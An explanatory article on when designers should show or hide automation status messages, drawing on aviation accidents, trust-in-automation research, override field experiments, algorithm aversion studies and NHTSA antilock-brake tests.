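# When to hide automation status from users: transparency and the risk of harmful overrides

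## What automation status messages are for, and why designers hide some of them

Automation means that a device or computer program does a job by itself that a person used to do. An autopilot holds an aircraft's course, and cruise control holds a car's speed. A person usually still chooses the goal, watches the result, or steps in when something goes wrong. To do this, the person needs automation status messages, which are signals about what the system is doing, whether it has failed, or why it acts as it does. They can be a lamp, a word on a screen, a chime or a vibrating pedal. They help the user decide whether to leave the automation alone or override it, which means to cancel, oppose or replace what it is doing.

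Operators still need status messages as automation improves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial its human operator becomes, an irony that *The ironies of human factors* (2025) revisits. Supervisors who do not understand the process cannot tell whether the automation is handling it correctly, and they are of no use if they have to take over.

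According to *Automation*, a chapter of the design standard that the US Federal Aviation Administration issued in 2003, an automated system should at least keep the user informed of its operating mode, intent, function and output, and report any failure or degradation. But the chapter also advises against interrupting users during heavy workload or at critical moments, and notes that some data may be of no use to them. Designers therefore have to choose which messages to show. Leaving one out may mean that a user never learns of a fault that was easy to correct, but including it may prompt a harmful override, one that leaves the outcome worse than if the user had left the automation alone.

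### What a designer can hide, and from whom

"Hiding" covers at least five different omissions.

- The existence of a function. Boeing left an automatic flight-control function of the 737 MAX out of its pilots' manuals.
- What the automation is doing now. This includes its mode, the state that determines what a given control will do. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) gives the household case: someone presses the power button on a universal remote to start the DVD player and turns off the television, because the remote was still in its TV mode.
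- The fact that it has failed. One common form is the silent fallback, a switch to a backup system, mode or model without telling the user.
- Its reasons, or how sure it is. A navigation app can send a driver down a side road without mentioning the accident ahead, or how rough its estimate of the delay is.
- Raw internal data. A car's engine computer takes in a stream of sensor readings, and the driver sees at most one amber lamp.

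How much users lose depends greatly on what is hidden. A driver loses very little by never seeing the voltage of an oxygen sensor, but a pilot who does not know that a function exists cannot check its state, recognise its failure or think of switching it off. Evidence that people cope well without raw data therefore does not show that they cope without being told of a failure.

Designers also choose whom to hide information from, and for how long. A car's fault codes, for example, are hidden from the driver but available to a mechanic who plugs in a reader. If the designer also withholds information from the regulator, the only outsider with the power to object loses the chance to do so. Some hiding is temporary. In alert inhibition, the designer holds an alert back for a set time or under set conditions, as when cockpit systems suppress certain interruptions during takeoff and landing. Designers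 can also keep information off the main display but show it to any user who asks, which is known as detail on demand. The FAA chapter allows for this range, with some data always in view, some available when the user wants it, and some not provided. Transparency usually means how much of a system's actions, reasons and uncertainty the user can see on its display, so it is a matter of degree and depends on who the user is.

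### The case for showing

In February 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power over the Pacific. The loss would have swung the nose to the right, but the autopilot corrected for it until it could do no more. By then the crew had no time to work out the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it, and it was severely damaged.

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman used this accident to argue that the problem was poor feedback, rather than too much automation in aircraft, as was commonly claimed. To separate the two explanations, Norman compared a captain who hands control to the autopilot with one who hands it to the first officer. The captain gives up the same task in both cases, but a first officer who had to keep pushing the controls further would probably have said something like "I seem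 to be correcting this thing more and more", whereas the autopilot made the same corrections without reporting them.

Norman also describes a crash in which silence from a human partner did the same damage as silence from a machine. In 1979 a commuter aircraft flew into the ground on approach to Cape Cod. The captain had become incapacitated, and the first officer had not realised because this captain hardly ever answered callouts. When United Airlines staged subtle incapacitation in a simulator, a quarter of the aircraft crashed.

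Norman's argument is plausible, but it rests on three incidents and a thought experiment, and he only announces the formal experiment that would test it. Two of the incidents also complicate the argument, because the crews had visible evidence of the problem but nothing drew their attention to it. On the 747, the autopilot physically turned the control wheel as it corrected. The same thing happened on another flight, where the autopilot held the aircraft level after a fuel leak unbalanced it, and nobody noticed the turned wheel until the second officer had spotted an odd fuel reading. Norman took part in an informal repeat of that incident in a simulator, and the second officer there also missed the wheel, despite having read the report.

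Norman thought designers leave out such feedback partly from insensitivity, but partly for the natural reason that the automation works without it. A designer asked to build a device that controls some function has finished the job once the device does so. Users need feedback only because equipment fails and unexpected things happen, and the designer's instructions tend to omit those cases.

A larger body of research on airline crews supports the diagnosis. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew together simulator studies, surveys and incident reports. They described cockpit automation as "strong but sometimes silent" because it has the authority to do a great deal but gives few signs of what it is doing. Pilots recounting incidents asked "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" These systems can change mode without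 a direct command, in response to sensor readings or their own internal logic. The crew then acts on an outdated idea of what the aircraft will do, which leads to what researchers call an automation surprise. Woods and Sarter found the risk greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user's understanding of it has gaps, and feedback is weak.

Crews generally noticed these mismatches when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying straight through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays. By then it can be too late. Yet the cockpit did display the mode, in small text on the main flight instrument. Woods and Sarter therefore distinguish the availability of data, meaning it is present somewhere, from its observability, meaning how much mental work a person must do to understand it. A designer can comply with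 a disclosure rule and still leave the user effectively uninformed.

### The case for hiding

Showing information on the display may not be enough, and adding more can make matters worse. Woods and Sarter warn that when designers respond to each incident with another indicator, the crew has to find the one that matters among more symbols, sounds and alarms. Operators also have more information to handle as trouble in the underlying process grows, so the demands of an interface with many messages peak when they have the least attention to spare.

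False alarms, which report a condition that is absent, do damage more slowly. Norman, who advocated feedback, wrote that too much of it becomes a nagging "back-seat driver". He called the overuse of alarms a good example of how not to inform people. Each instrument had its own single threshold and buzzer, and the alarms were numerous and unreliable.

An accurate, timely message can still cause harm if the user misreads it. People interpret a signal according to how they think the machine works, so a sign of normal operation can look like a fault. For example, some drivers ease off the brake when antilock braking makes the pedal shudder. This is the most direct argument for hiding a message, because the automation was working correctly and the message caused the harm.

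People are also biased judges of when to step in. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research from several disciplines, describes an experiment in which participants had more confidence in their own ability than in an automated aid, even though the aid did exactly as well as they did. The experimenters had based its performance on the participants' own behaviour. A message that invites a takeover may therefore reach someone who is already inclined to take over.

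Most of these objections are to crude messages, and the advocates of feedback share them. Woods and Sarter thought that a sound whenever the automation adjusts the trim, the setting that keeps an aircraft in balance, might well be too much. They wanted feedback that builds in stages as the automation has more difficulty or nears the limit of its authority. That would have helped the crew of the 747 and stayed silent on an ordinary flight. But it may not be possible to build such feedback for faults that nobody has foreseen. Norman conceded that any competent programmer could write a check for unusual rudder correction, but the next anomaly will involve a different system, and in 1989 nobody knew how to solve the general problem. When designers can't build a selective message, they have to choose between a crude one and none.

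### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

To predict how a status message will affect users, a designer needs to understand how people come to rely on machines. In 1997, the researchers Parasuraman and Riley supplied four terms for this that the field still uses.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Choosing to switch automation on or off | A driver sets cruise control on an empty motorway and cancels it in traffic |
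| Misuse | Relying on automation too much, so that monitoring or judgement fails | A driver follows the satnav past a sign saying that the road is closed |
| Disuse | Neglecting or underusing automation | A cook takes the battery out of a smoke alarm that goes off at every slice of toast |
| Abuse | Automating a job without due regard for how the people around it will perform | A shop installs a dozen self-checkouts and leaves one assistant to clear all their errors |

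Unlike the others, abuse is something that designers and managers do. The designer Norman describes, who omits feedback because the device runs without it, comes close to abuse. According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often occur because whoever set the alarm's sensitivity did not consider how rare the dangerous condition is.

Lee and See explain misuse and disuse partly through trust, which they define as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the automation's capability and leads to misuse, while distrust falls short of it and leads to disuse. A writer who accepts a spelling checker's corrections to ordinary words but double-checks its changes to surnames has calibrated trust in it. One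 overall level of trust would not be enough, because the checker is more reliable for ordinary words than for surnames.

Lee and See describe more serious cases. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. By contrast, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers, so the mills lost part of the controllers' benefit.

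Long stretches of good performance encourage overtrust. In a later essay on self-driving cars, Norman recalled having argued that automation is most dangerous "when it was mostly there", because the people supervising it become complacent. The experiments that Lee and See review support this, except that people whose only task was to watch the automation caught almost all of its failures. People who also had other work missed many more, and experienced pilots facing rare faults did no better. A quiet indicator that users notice in a demonstration, when they are looking straight at it, may go unnoticed in a busy cockpit or kitchen.

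Faults lower users' trust in automation, and a small fault with unpredictable effects lowers it more than a large, consistent one. But people will keep relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. In one study, pilots who knew that a display predicting aircraft movements was only partly reliable divided their attention sensibly between its predictions and the raw data. These results favour telling users about limits in advance, at a calm moment, and they weaken the argument that any admission of weakness will drive people away. Hiding faults to keep users' confidence high goes against Lee and See's first piece of advice, which is to design for appropriate trust, not greater trust.

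### Benevolent deception

Some designers go beyond leaving a message out and let the user believe something false. In *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) argued that researchers had focused on eliminating malicious deception and had ignored deception's positive uses. They define benevolent deception as deception "aimed at benefitting the user as well as the developer".

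One of their examples, retold in Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?*, comes from the telephone networks of the 1960s. The switching hardware occasionally misdialled. The engineers could have cut the call off or played an error message, but they judged it less obtrusive to let the call go through to the wrong number. Most callers assumed they had made the mistake themselves, hung up and tried again. Netflix has used a gentler version of this. When its servers fail or become overloaded, it silently replaces personal recommendations with a list of popular films, a change few viewers would notice.

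The telephone engineers' decision can be defended. Callers' next step was to redial with or without an error message, so leaving it out did very little harm on any single call. But the arrangement suited the telephone company at least as well as it suited callers. It kept up what Adar and his co-authors call "the illusion of an infallible phone system" by letting customers take the blame.

Pacific Standard reports that Adar looked for a clear line between deception that benefits the user and deception that benefits the owner at the user's expense. The published definition of benevolent deception gives users no such line to apply, because it includes deception that also benefits the developer and lets the developer judge whether the user benefits. The magazine compares this to doctors who soften a diagnosis, since one party has nearly all the information and the other may well resent the practice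 on finding out. Many users will never find out. A caller who assumes they misdialed when a phone switch fails does not complain, and without complaints the company has less reason to repair its switches.

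## Weighing a message by what users will do with it

Suppose a greenhouse has a controller that opens and closes the roof vents. When its temperature readings look odd, the display shows "Unusual temperature", and the grower can switch to manual control. Taking over may save the plants if the controller has gone wrong, but may damage them if it is working properly. Whether the designer should include the message depends on how often growers will take over in each case and how much harm is at stake.

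### A formula for a single message

The formula below combines these considerations. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from a published standard.

**Net benefit of showing = p(a₁ − a₀)G − (1 − p)(b₁ − b₀)L − C**

| Symbol | Meaning | Greenhouse example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the automation is wrong when the message appears | 0.10 |
| a₁ − a₀ | Chance of an override with the message, minus the chance without it, when the automation is wrong | 0.60 |
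| b₁ − b₀ | The same difference when the automation is right | 0.30 |
| G | Harm that a correct override averts | 100 |
| L | Harm that a wrong override does | 20 |
| C | Cost in attention each time the message appears | 1 |

The first term, the benefit of the extra correct overrides, is 0.10 × 0.60 × 100 = 6. The second, the harm from the extra wrong ones, is 0.90 × 0.30 × 20 = 5.4. Subtracting this harm and 1 for the burden on users' attention leaves −0.4. The formula measures everything against having no message, so hiding the message scores zero and is slightly better on these figures. The message scores lower because the controller is right nine times out of ten when it appears. This is so even though the message raises the chance of an override twice as much when the controller is wrong, and a correct override averts five times the harm that a wrong one does.

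Setting the net benefit to zero and solving for p gives the break-even point:

**p = [(b₁ − b₀)L + C] / [(a₁ − a₀)G + (b₁ − b₀)L] = 7/66 ≈ 0.106**

The message is worth showing if the controller is wrong more than about 10.6% of the times the message appears. That threshold is too close to the assumed 10% for this result alone to justify hiding a message. At 11%, the net benefit of showing it would be about +0.3, and a designer would need thousands of observations to tell 10% from 11%. The designer can also change p, the predictive value of the alert, by adjusting what triggers it.

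Rewording the message makes a much bigger difference. "Unusual temperature" gives growers no way to find out whether the controller needs help, so some take over when they shouldn't. The designer could replace it with "Check the thermometer by the door. Take over only if it is above 35°C." Growers with a faulty controller would take over as often as before, but most of the others would see a normal reading and leave the vents alone. If this cuts b₁ − b₀ from 0.30 to 0.05, the second term shrinks from 5.4 to 0.9 and the net benefit becomes +4.1, which is better than with the original message or no message. Walking to the thermometer takes effort, so C would probably rise, but the new message would stay worthwhile until C reached 5.1. The break-even value of p also falls to about 0.033.

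Some messages reduce harmful overrides. A grower who hears the vents open at midnight may assume a fault and shut them, but one who sees "Scheduled airing until 00:30" will probably go back to bed. Then b₁ − b₀ is negative and the second term adds to the benefit. The message can be worth showing even if the automation is never wrong when the message appears.

### What the formula leaves out

G is an average, so rare catastrophes can raise it substantially and still be easy to miss. Suppose that one controller failure in a thousand costs 100,000 instead of 100. The average value of G roughly doubles, to 200, and the net benefit of the original message rises from −0.4 to +5.6. A designer who studied 200 failures would still have an 82% chance of seeing no such case.

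Automated pricing has produced losses of this kind. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention a textbook that pricing software listed at $23 million, and thousands of products that went on sale for £0.01, costing many small sellers up to £100,000. Averaging the cost of pricing errors over a few ordinary weeks would not have predicted losses that large. A shopkeeper who saw the prices would have spotted the mistake at once.

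The formula also treats each appearance of the message as a separate event, but users learn from one to the next. Growers who walk to the thermometer nine times and find no problem may not go the tenth time, so a₁ drifts down towards a₀. Some may stop trusting the controller and start taking over even when there is no message. Hiding the message can also do delayed harm, because growers who never find out when the controller performs poorly don't learn its limits, and they will run the vents less well when they have to take over.

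Finally, users may have a right to know about something even if they can't act on it. Under the formula, an error message for the misdialled telephone calls of the 1960s has a net benefit of −C, because callers would have redialled anyway. The formula leaves out their interest in knowing whose fault the wrong number was. It also does not distinguish between people who gain and people who lose. A company that counts only its own costs in G and L can reach a different answer from one that also counts its customers' costs.

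### Whether overrides help in practice

Few designers know these quantities for their own products, but several companies have let researchers examine what happens when employees overrule a computer's recommendation. The researchers tested whether employees who chose to override did more good than harm, which a designer needs to know before inviting more overrides. They did not test messages, because the employees could already see the recommendations.

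Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a car-parts retailer whose software recommended which products to remove from which stores. The retailer's merchants, who manage the product range, could overrule it and keep a product. For each of 4,397 products, the company followed the software in about 15% of stores, chosen at random, and let the merchant decide in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

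The results varied by type of product, however. Merchants did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. This pattern would fit the usual reason for allowing overrides, which is that managers may have private information (relevant facts that the software lacks). A growing product has a short sales history, so the software has little data to use, but a merchant may have heard from a supplier that demand is about to rise. For an old product, the software has plenty of data and the merchant probably has little to add.

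A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite overall result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants change the demand forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm. Profits were 4.92% higher on average than with no human intervention. The two results may mean that people should correct a machine's inputs and leave its decisions alone, but the merchants in the two experiments were also making different kinds of decision, so the comparison can't establish it.

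The benefit was also very uneven. The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. Kesavan and colleagues ranked the products by the previous year's gross margin, and the top fifth accounted for about 97% of the total gain from human adjustments. Between the 10th and 40th percentiles, adjustments slightly reduced profits. Merchants again helped most with growing products, which made up only 3% of the range. If the same pattern held elsewhere, a company would do better to ask its merchants about a few important or new products than to send them every forecast.

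The same researchers worked out when an adjustment makes a forecast more accurate. Let ε be the algorithm's error, meaning its forecast minus the true demand, and let η be the amount that the manager adds. The variance of the error after the adjustment is

**var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η)**

A manager's adjustments add variance, var(η), because people are inconsistent. They can offset this only if the covariance is negative, meaning the manager tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. If the adjustments have no overall bias, they reduce the variance only when cov(ε, η) is below −½var(η), so a manager who knows something relevant can still make the forecast worse. The merchants in the experiment easily met this condition. Their adjustments added variance of about 2,361, so the covariance had to be below −1,181, and it was −2,065.

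Hiring managers have more reason than most to think they know something a machine does not, because they meet the applicants. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examines 15 firms that introduced an online test for a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test graded applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. The researchers recorded an exception when a manager hired someone over an applicant with a better grade. Their data covered about 91,000 hires by 445 managers after the test was introduced.

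A one standard deviation higher exception rate for a manager went with hires staying 6–7% less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they had useful private information, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better workers. Turnover matters a lot in this job because half the workers left within 99 days, and the firms paid to train them for the first weeks of that time.

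Managers chose how many exceptions to make, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment. The researchers also couldn't see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because green applicants turned the job down. But the result held when they looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as vacancies. They also compared workers hired as exceptions with better-graded applicants who were passed over at first but hired later. Green applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 14% longer in the job than the red applicant did. Those passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4% longer, although that estimate is uncertain.

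In the six firms with data on output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that managers were giving up some loyalty to get faster workers. Their results still don't show that every exception was a mistake, because managers who rarely overruled the test may have picked the right occasions to do so.

Research on sales forecasts helps to identify those occasions. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four British-based companies where staff could adjust the software's statistical forecasts. On average, staff adjusted 75% of the forecasts. Excluding one company, a retailer, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points, a modest improvement for so much work.

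Large adjustments generally improved forecasts. Small ones did little good and sometimes made forecasts worse, as Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) also found in a fuller analysis, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that large changes take some nerve, so people make them only when they have a good reason, such as a planned promotion. Forecasters seemed to make many of the small changes to show that they were doing their job.

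The direction of an adjustment mattered even more. Over a third of the upward adjustments should have been downward, apparently because the forecasters were too optimistic. If the companies outside retail had banned only upward adjustments, the improvement would have been more than 20 percentage points instead of 3.6. A designer who had this kind of information could ask users for a reason before accepting an upward change but let downward ones through.

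The retailer's upward adjustments more than doubled the average error, from 32% to 65%. But its staff were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than predicting the most likely sales. An override that looks harmful may be sensible for someone with a different goal, so designers should find out what users are trying to achieve before putting a value on L.

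A newer analysis is less favourable to the forecasters. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of products. Downward adjustments again did better than upward ones. They found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the algorithm lacked, and forecasters often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues. Evidently, people who have private information don't always base their overrides on it.

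### How people react to a machine's mistakes

Users with no private information will do worse on average if they override a machine that is more accurate than they are. Many people do it anyway, and messages about errors may encourage them. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) is named for people's tendency to choose human forecasts over better ones from an algorithm, and reports five experiments with a total of 2,367 participants.

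In the first experiment, participants and a statistical model used details from real business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Some participants watched the model make 15 predictions and learned the true results. Others made 15 predictions themselves, a third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students.

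Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though it would have earned people more on average in every experiment. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the student task and about twice as large in a task about airline passengers. Across the five experiments, 83% of the participants who saw both sets of results had seen the model do better, but the group that saw both was still among the least likely to choose it.

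People seemed to hold errors against the model more than against humans. In all four experiments that tested this, seeing the model's results reduced participants' confidence in the model. Seeing a person's results, which were worse, significantly reduced confidence in the person in only one of them. So a message that reports each error could increase b₁, the chance of an override when the automation is right, even if the designer also shows that the automation does better overall.

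People's confidence in their own ability also affected their willingness to rely on the model. In the second experiment, some participants earned a bonus for getting within 20 percentiles of the right answer, an easy target. They were more confident in their own predictions than participants with harder targets and less willing to rely on the model, although their opinion of the model was no lower. Designers should therefore expect more unnecessary overrides of jobs that feel easy to the user.

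Later research suggests this aversion is not universal. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, cite work in which people found the same argument more convincing when they thought it came from a computer system than from a human. Participants kept this preference even after seeing the system make mistakes.

The kind of mistake may explain part of the disagreement. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, reports four experiments on errors that even people with little expertise can recognise. These errors put people off more than equally large ones that were harder to spot, whether they came from a predictive model or a large language model. One experiment directly replicated an influential earlier study, and its results suggest that blatant mistakes contributed to the aversion there too.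 But participants reacted in much the same way to people who made blatant mistakes, so some of what looks like prejudice against machines may be an ordinary reaction to obvious incompetence.

If errors that look absurd damage trust most, designers should fix them first, even when they do little harm. A satnav that directs someone into a lake will lose more trust than one that regularly picks a route five minutes too long. Leaving out a message won't do much to preserve trust in the first case, since the driver can see the lake.

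People can also reject a lot of good advice even when the adviser hasn't failed dramatically. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the rate of rejecting correct advice from a computerised adviser was 45.1% among the American public and 44.4% at West Point. These figures don't show how much a status message would add to unnecessary disagreement, which is what b₁ − b₀ measures.

Hiding the machine's errors would probably have earned Dietvorst's participants more money, but that depended on the model being better on average and the participants having nothing to add. Designers can rarely be sure of both. A less drastic option is to limit how much users can change the output. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*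 (2025) lists giving users some control over the output as one of the main remedies. At the companies Fildes and Goodwin studied, small adjustments mostly wasted time but did relatively little damage. Allowing them could be worthwhile if it stops people from abandoning a good system.

### When users know something the machine does not

Even users with valuable private information often apply it badly. Imagine a shop manager who orders ice cream with the help of an algorithm. The algorithm predicts sales of 100 tubs, the manager predicts 140, and the manager orders 120. If the manager expected 140 because of a street festival that the algorithm has no data on, 120 may be too few. If 140 was only a hunch, 120 is probably too many. A manager who always splits the difference will trust the algorithm too much in the first case and too little in the second.

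In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) describe a habit they call naïve advice weighting, in which people average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights every time, whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. In an online experiment where participants predicted demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions, this habit increased their errors by 20–61%.

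The researchers then tried feature transparency, which means showing users what information the algorithm takes into account. Errors fell by 25%, even though users were not told how the algorithm combined its inputs. A shop manager who knows that the algorithm already allows for the weather but has no data on festivals can more easily see which reasons for changing the order are good ones. In a third experiment, the researchers steered participants away from averaging and towards adjusting only for their private information, and errors fell by 34%.

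This is the most direct evidence here that changing what users see can improve their overrides. It comes from an online prediction task in which people knew some useful facts that the algorithm didn't, so the benefit would be smaller for users who have little to add. A list of inputs would also be of little use to someone with two seconds to react.

The wording of the request also matters. A company could ask an employee for a forecast, or ask how much the algorithm should change its own forecast to allow for information it doesn't use. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong) uses simplified mathematical models to prove that the second question leads to more accurate predictions, because people's judgements contain random error. The manager then only has to estimate the effect of the festival, rather than total ice cream sales, which include what the algorithm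 has already worked out.

Users also need to check that their information is new. A doctor who agrees with an AI system after looking at the same scan has less independent evidence than it may seem. Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a mathematical model of when AI advice helps or harms people with private information.

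Sometimes the best policy may be not to ask for human input. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied people who checked facts with the help of AI. These people gave too little weight to confident AI predictions, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information and less because they lacked confidence in the AI. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and send the uncertain ones to people, with the AI's prediction fully visible. Most of the gain came from dividing up the cases, and showing people the prediction added a negligible amount. In terms of the formula, the designer asks for help only when p is high. This works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, because cases where the AI is confidently wrong would never reach the people who might have caught the mistake.

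A designer can start looking for users' private information by listing the automation's inputs and asking what else users can see, hear or find out. For example, a driver can see a police officer waving traffic away from a junction, and a planner may know about next month's promotion. If users have no extra information, a message that invites an override has little benefit unless the machine is likely to fail in a way that users can recognise.

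The designer should then test whether users' overrides help. Fildes and Goodwin recommend recording the reason for every adjustment. In their survey, 69% of companies claimed to do this, but none of the four companies they observed did it effectively. Recording reasons is not enough, because people are good at explaining random movements. The car-parts retailer's method is more reliable. Where a mistake would do little harm and could be reversed, a company can ignore a random sample of its users' overrides and compare the results with those of the overrides it accepts.

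## Feedback that may prompt harmful overrides: antilock brakes and AirAsia flight 8501

Researchers cannot safely block a random sample of overrides by drivers in emergency stops or pilots in flight, so evidence on harmful overrides in vehicles comes from crash records, surveys, staged emergencies and accident investigations. Two cases seem to favour hiding automation status especially strongly. When antilock brakes activate, the pedal shakes, and a driver who mistakes this for a fault may release the pedal. On AirAsia flight 8501, a caution about a minor fault kept returning until the crew tried a remedy that disconnected the autopilot.

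### Why the brake pedal shakes

If a driver brakes too hard, the wheels stop turning and the tyres slide. A sliding tyre usually grips the road less than a rolling one, and sliding front wheels cannot steer the car. To prevent this, antilock brakes use sensors to measure how fast the wheels are turning. When a wheel slows so abruptly that it is about to lock, a computer closes one valve to stop the brake pressure from rising and opens another to reduce it. The system restores the pressure once the wheel picks up speed, and repeats this cycle several times a second. In common designs, a pump pushes the released fluid back towards the pedal, and the driver feels the pedal pulse.

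The brake pedal's pulsation accurately indicates that the tyres have reached the limit of their grip and that the antilock brakes are working properly, although engineers did not design it as a signal.

How much the system helps depends on the road. Mazzae, Barickman and colleagues (2003), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 5.2/5.3*, ran an experiment on two surfaces for the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). On the wet surface, the coefficient of friction was about 0.4 for a tyre on the point of sliding and 0.2 for one already sliding. Once the brakes are on, a car's stopping distance is roughly

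**d = v² / (2μg)**

where v is its speed, μ the coefficient of friction and g the acceleration due to gravity. From 35 mph, a car with perfect antilock brakes would stop in about 31 metres on the wet surface, and a car with locked wheels in about 62. On the dry surface the coefficients were 0.9 and 0.8, so the distances would be about 14 and 16 metres.

Basic antilock brakes can only reduce the pressure the driver applies. A driver who releases the pedal for half a second at 35 mph therefore travels about eight metres further before stopping. Easing off or pumping the pedal also lengthens the stop, although pumping is sensible on a slippery road in a car without antilock brakes. These are all harmful overrides because the car would have stopped sooner if the driver had kept pressing.

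### Crash records and what drivers said they would do

Early crash records suggested a problem with antilock brakes. In a preliminary evaluation for NHTSA in 1994, Kahane found that the brakes were associated with a 24% fall in fatal multi-vehicle crashes on wet roads and a 27% fall in fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. But fatal run-off-road crashes, in which a car rolls over or hits a fixed object, rose by 28%, and nonfatal ones rose by 19%.

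These figures fit poorly with the possible explanation that drivers mistook the shaking pedal for a fault and released the brake. A driver who does that on a wet road is likely to hit the car in front, but crashes between vehicles on wet roads fell. NHTSA also considered the opposite possibility, that drivers were using the new brakes too vigorously. A car with locked wheels slides straight on even if the driver swerves in panic, but a car with antilock brakes can still steer, so the swerve may take it off the road.

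NHTSA commissioned a telephone survey of about 3,500 US households in early 1999 to find out what drivers understood about antilock brakes. Mazzae, Garrott and Snyder (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 2*, report that 87% of respondents had heard of them. Only 33.5% knew that the pedal normally vibrates when the brakes activate, while 45.9% thought vibration meant something was wrong and 20.3% did not know. Among people with incomes above $75,000, 49% answered correctly, compared with only 21% of those with incomes below $30,000, so a designer who tested the pedal on well-paid colleagues would have overestimated how many customers understood it.

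The interviewers also asked what people would do if the pedal began to vibrate while they were stopping. About 30% said they would keep the pressure the same and 12% said they would press harder, both of which the researchers considered appropriate. Another 7% did not know, and about half chose something else. Owners of cars with antilock brakes did only slightly better, with 49% giving an appropriate answer compared with 41% of other drivers. In some cars the pedal also drops when the system activates. If it dropped to the floor, 45% of respondents said they would pump it and 25% said they would take their foot off.

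This is the best evidence that pedal feedback might cause harmful overrides. But the respondents were at home, imagining a sensation that many of them had never felt, whereas drivers making an emergency stop have no time to work out what the sensation means.

### What drivers did on a test track

Mazzae and colleagues put 245 drivers in that emergency. The drivers had reported never having activated antilock brakes, and the researchers told them that the study was about normal driving. After the drivers had passed an intersection on earlier laps, a foam car covered with a life-size photograph slid out from the right and blocked half their lane, 2.5 or 3 seconds before they would reach the intersection. Of these drivers, 192 met the foam car on dry asphalt at 45 mph and 53 met it on the wet surface at 35 mph.

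The experimenters left the antilock brakes on for some drivers and switched them off for the rest. They varied the strength of the feedback by using two models of car. The brake pedal vibrated lightly in the Chevrolet Lumina and heavily in the Ford Taurus.

The researchers found no sign in the video recordings that any driver tried to pump the brake or released it because the pedal startled them. This suggests that stronger feedback did not make drivers release the brake. The measurements are harder to interpret because they differ between the two cars in ways that could be mistaken for an effect of feedback.

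| Measure | Light feedback (Lumina) | Heavy feedback (Taurus) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the brake, wet, antilock on | 2.82 s | 1.34 s |
| Average time on the brake, wet, antilock off | 5.18 s | 1.04 s |
| Average time on the brake, dry, antilock on | 2.18 s | 2.21 s |
| Drivers who hit the foam car, wet, antilock on | 72% | 44% |
| Drivers who hit the foam car, wet, antilock off | 100% | 100% |
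| Drivers who hit the foam car, dry, antilock on | 33% | 42% |
| Drivers who hit the foam car, dry, antilock off | 44% | 47% |

Most of the gap in the top row cannot be due to drivers letting go early when the pedal shook hard, because people in the Taurus also braked much more briefly when the antilock system was off and could not shake the pedal. Something else about the car, or about how the equipment measured braking time, must explain most of it. The researchers advised caution with this measure.

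The crash results do not show that heavy feedback is dangerous either. On the wet surface, drivers with heavy feedback crashed less often, but each group had only 18 people and the difference could be due to chance. One dry-road result counts against heavy feedback. Among drivers who braked hard enough to activate the antilock system, about 7 of 11 crashed with heavy feedback and 8 of 30 with light. The published p-value of 0.0029 appears to be a misprint for 0.029, and an exact test, which is better for such small groups, gives about 0.06. The Taurus also slowed less sharply than the Lumina on dry asphalt with its antilock system off, so the car, rather than the feedback, may again be responsible.

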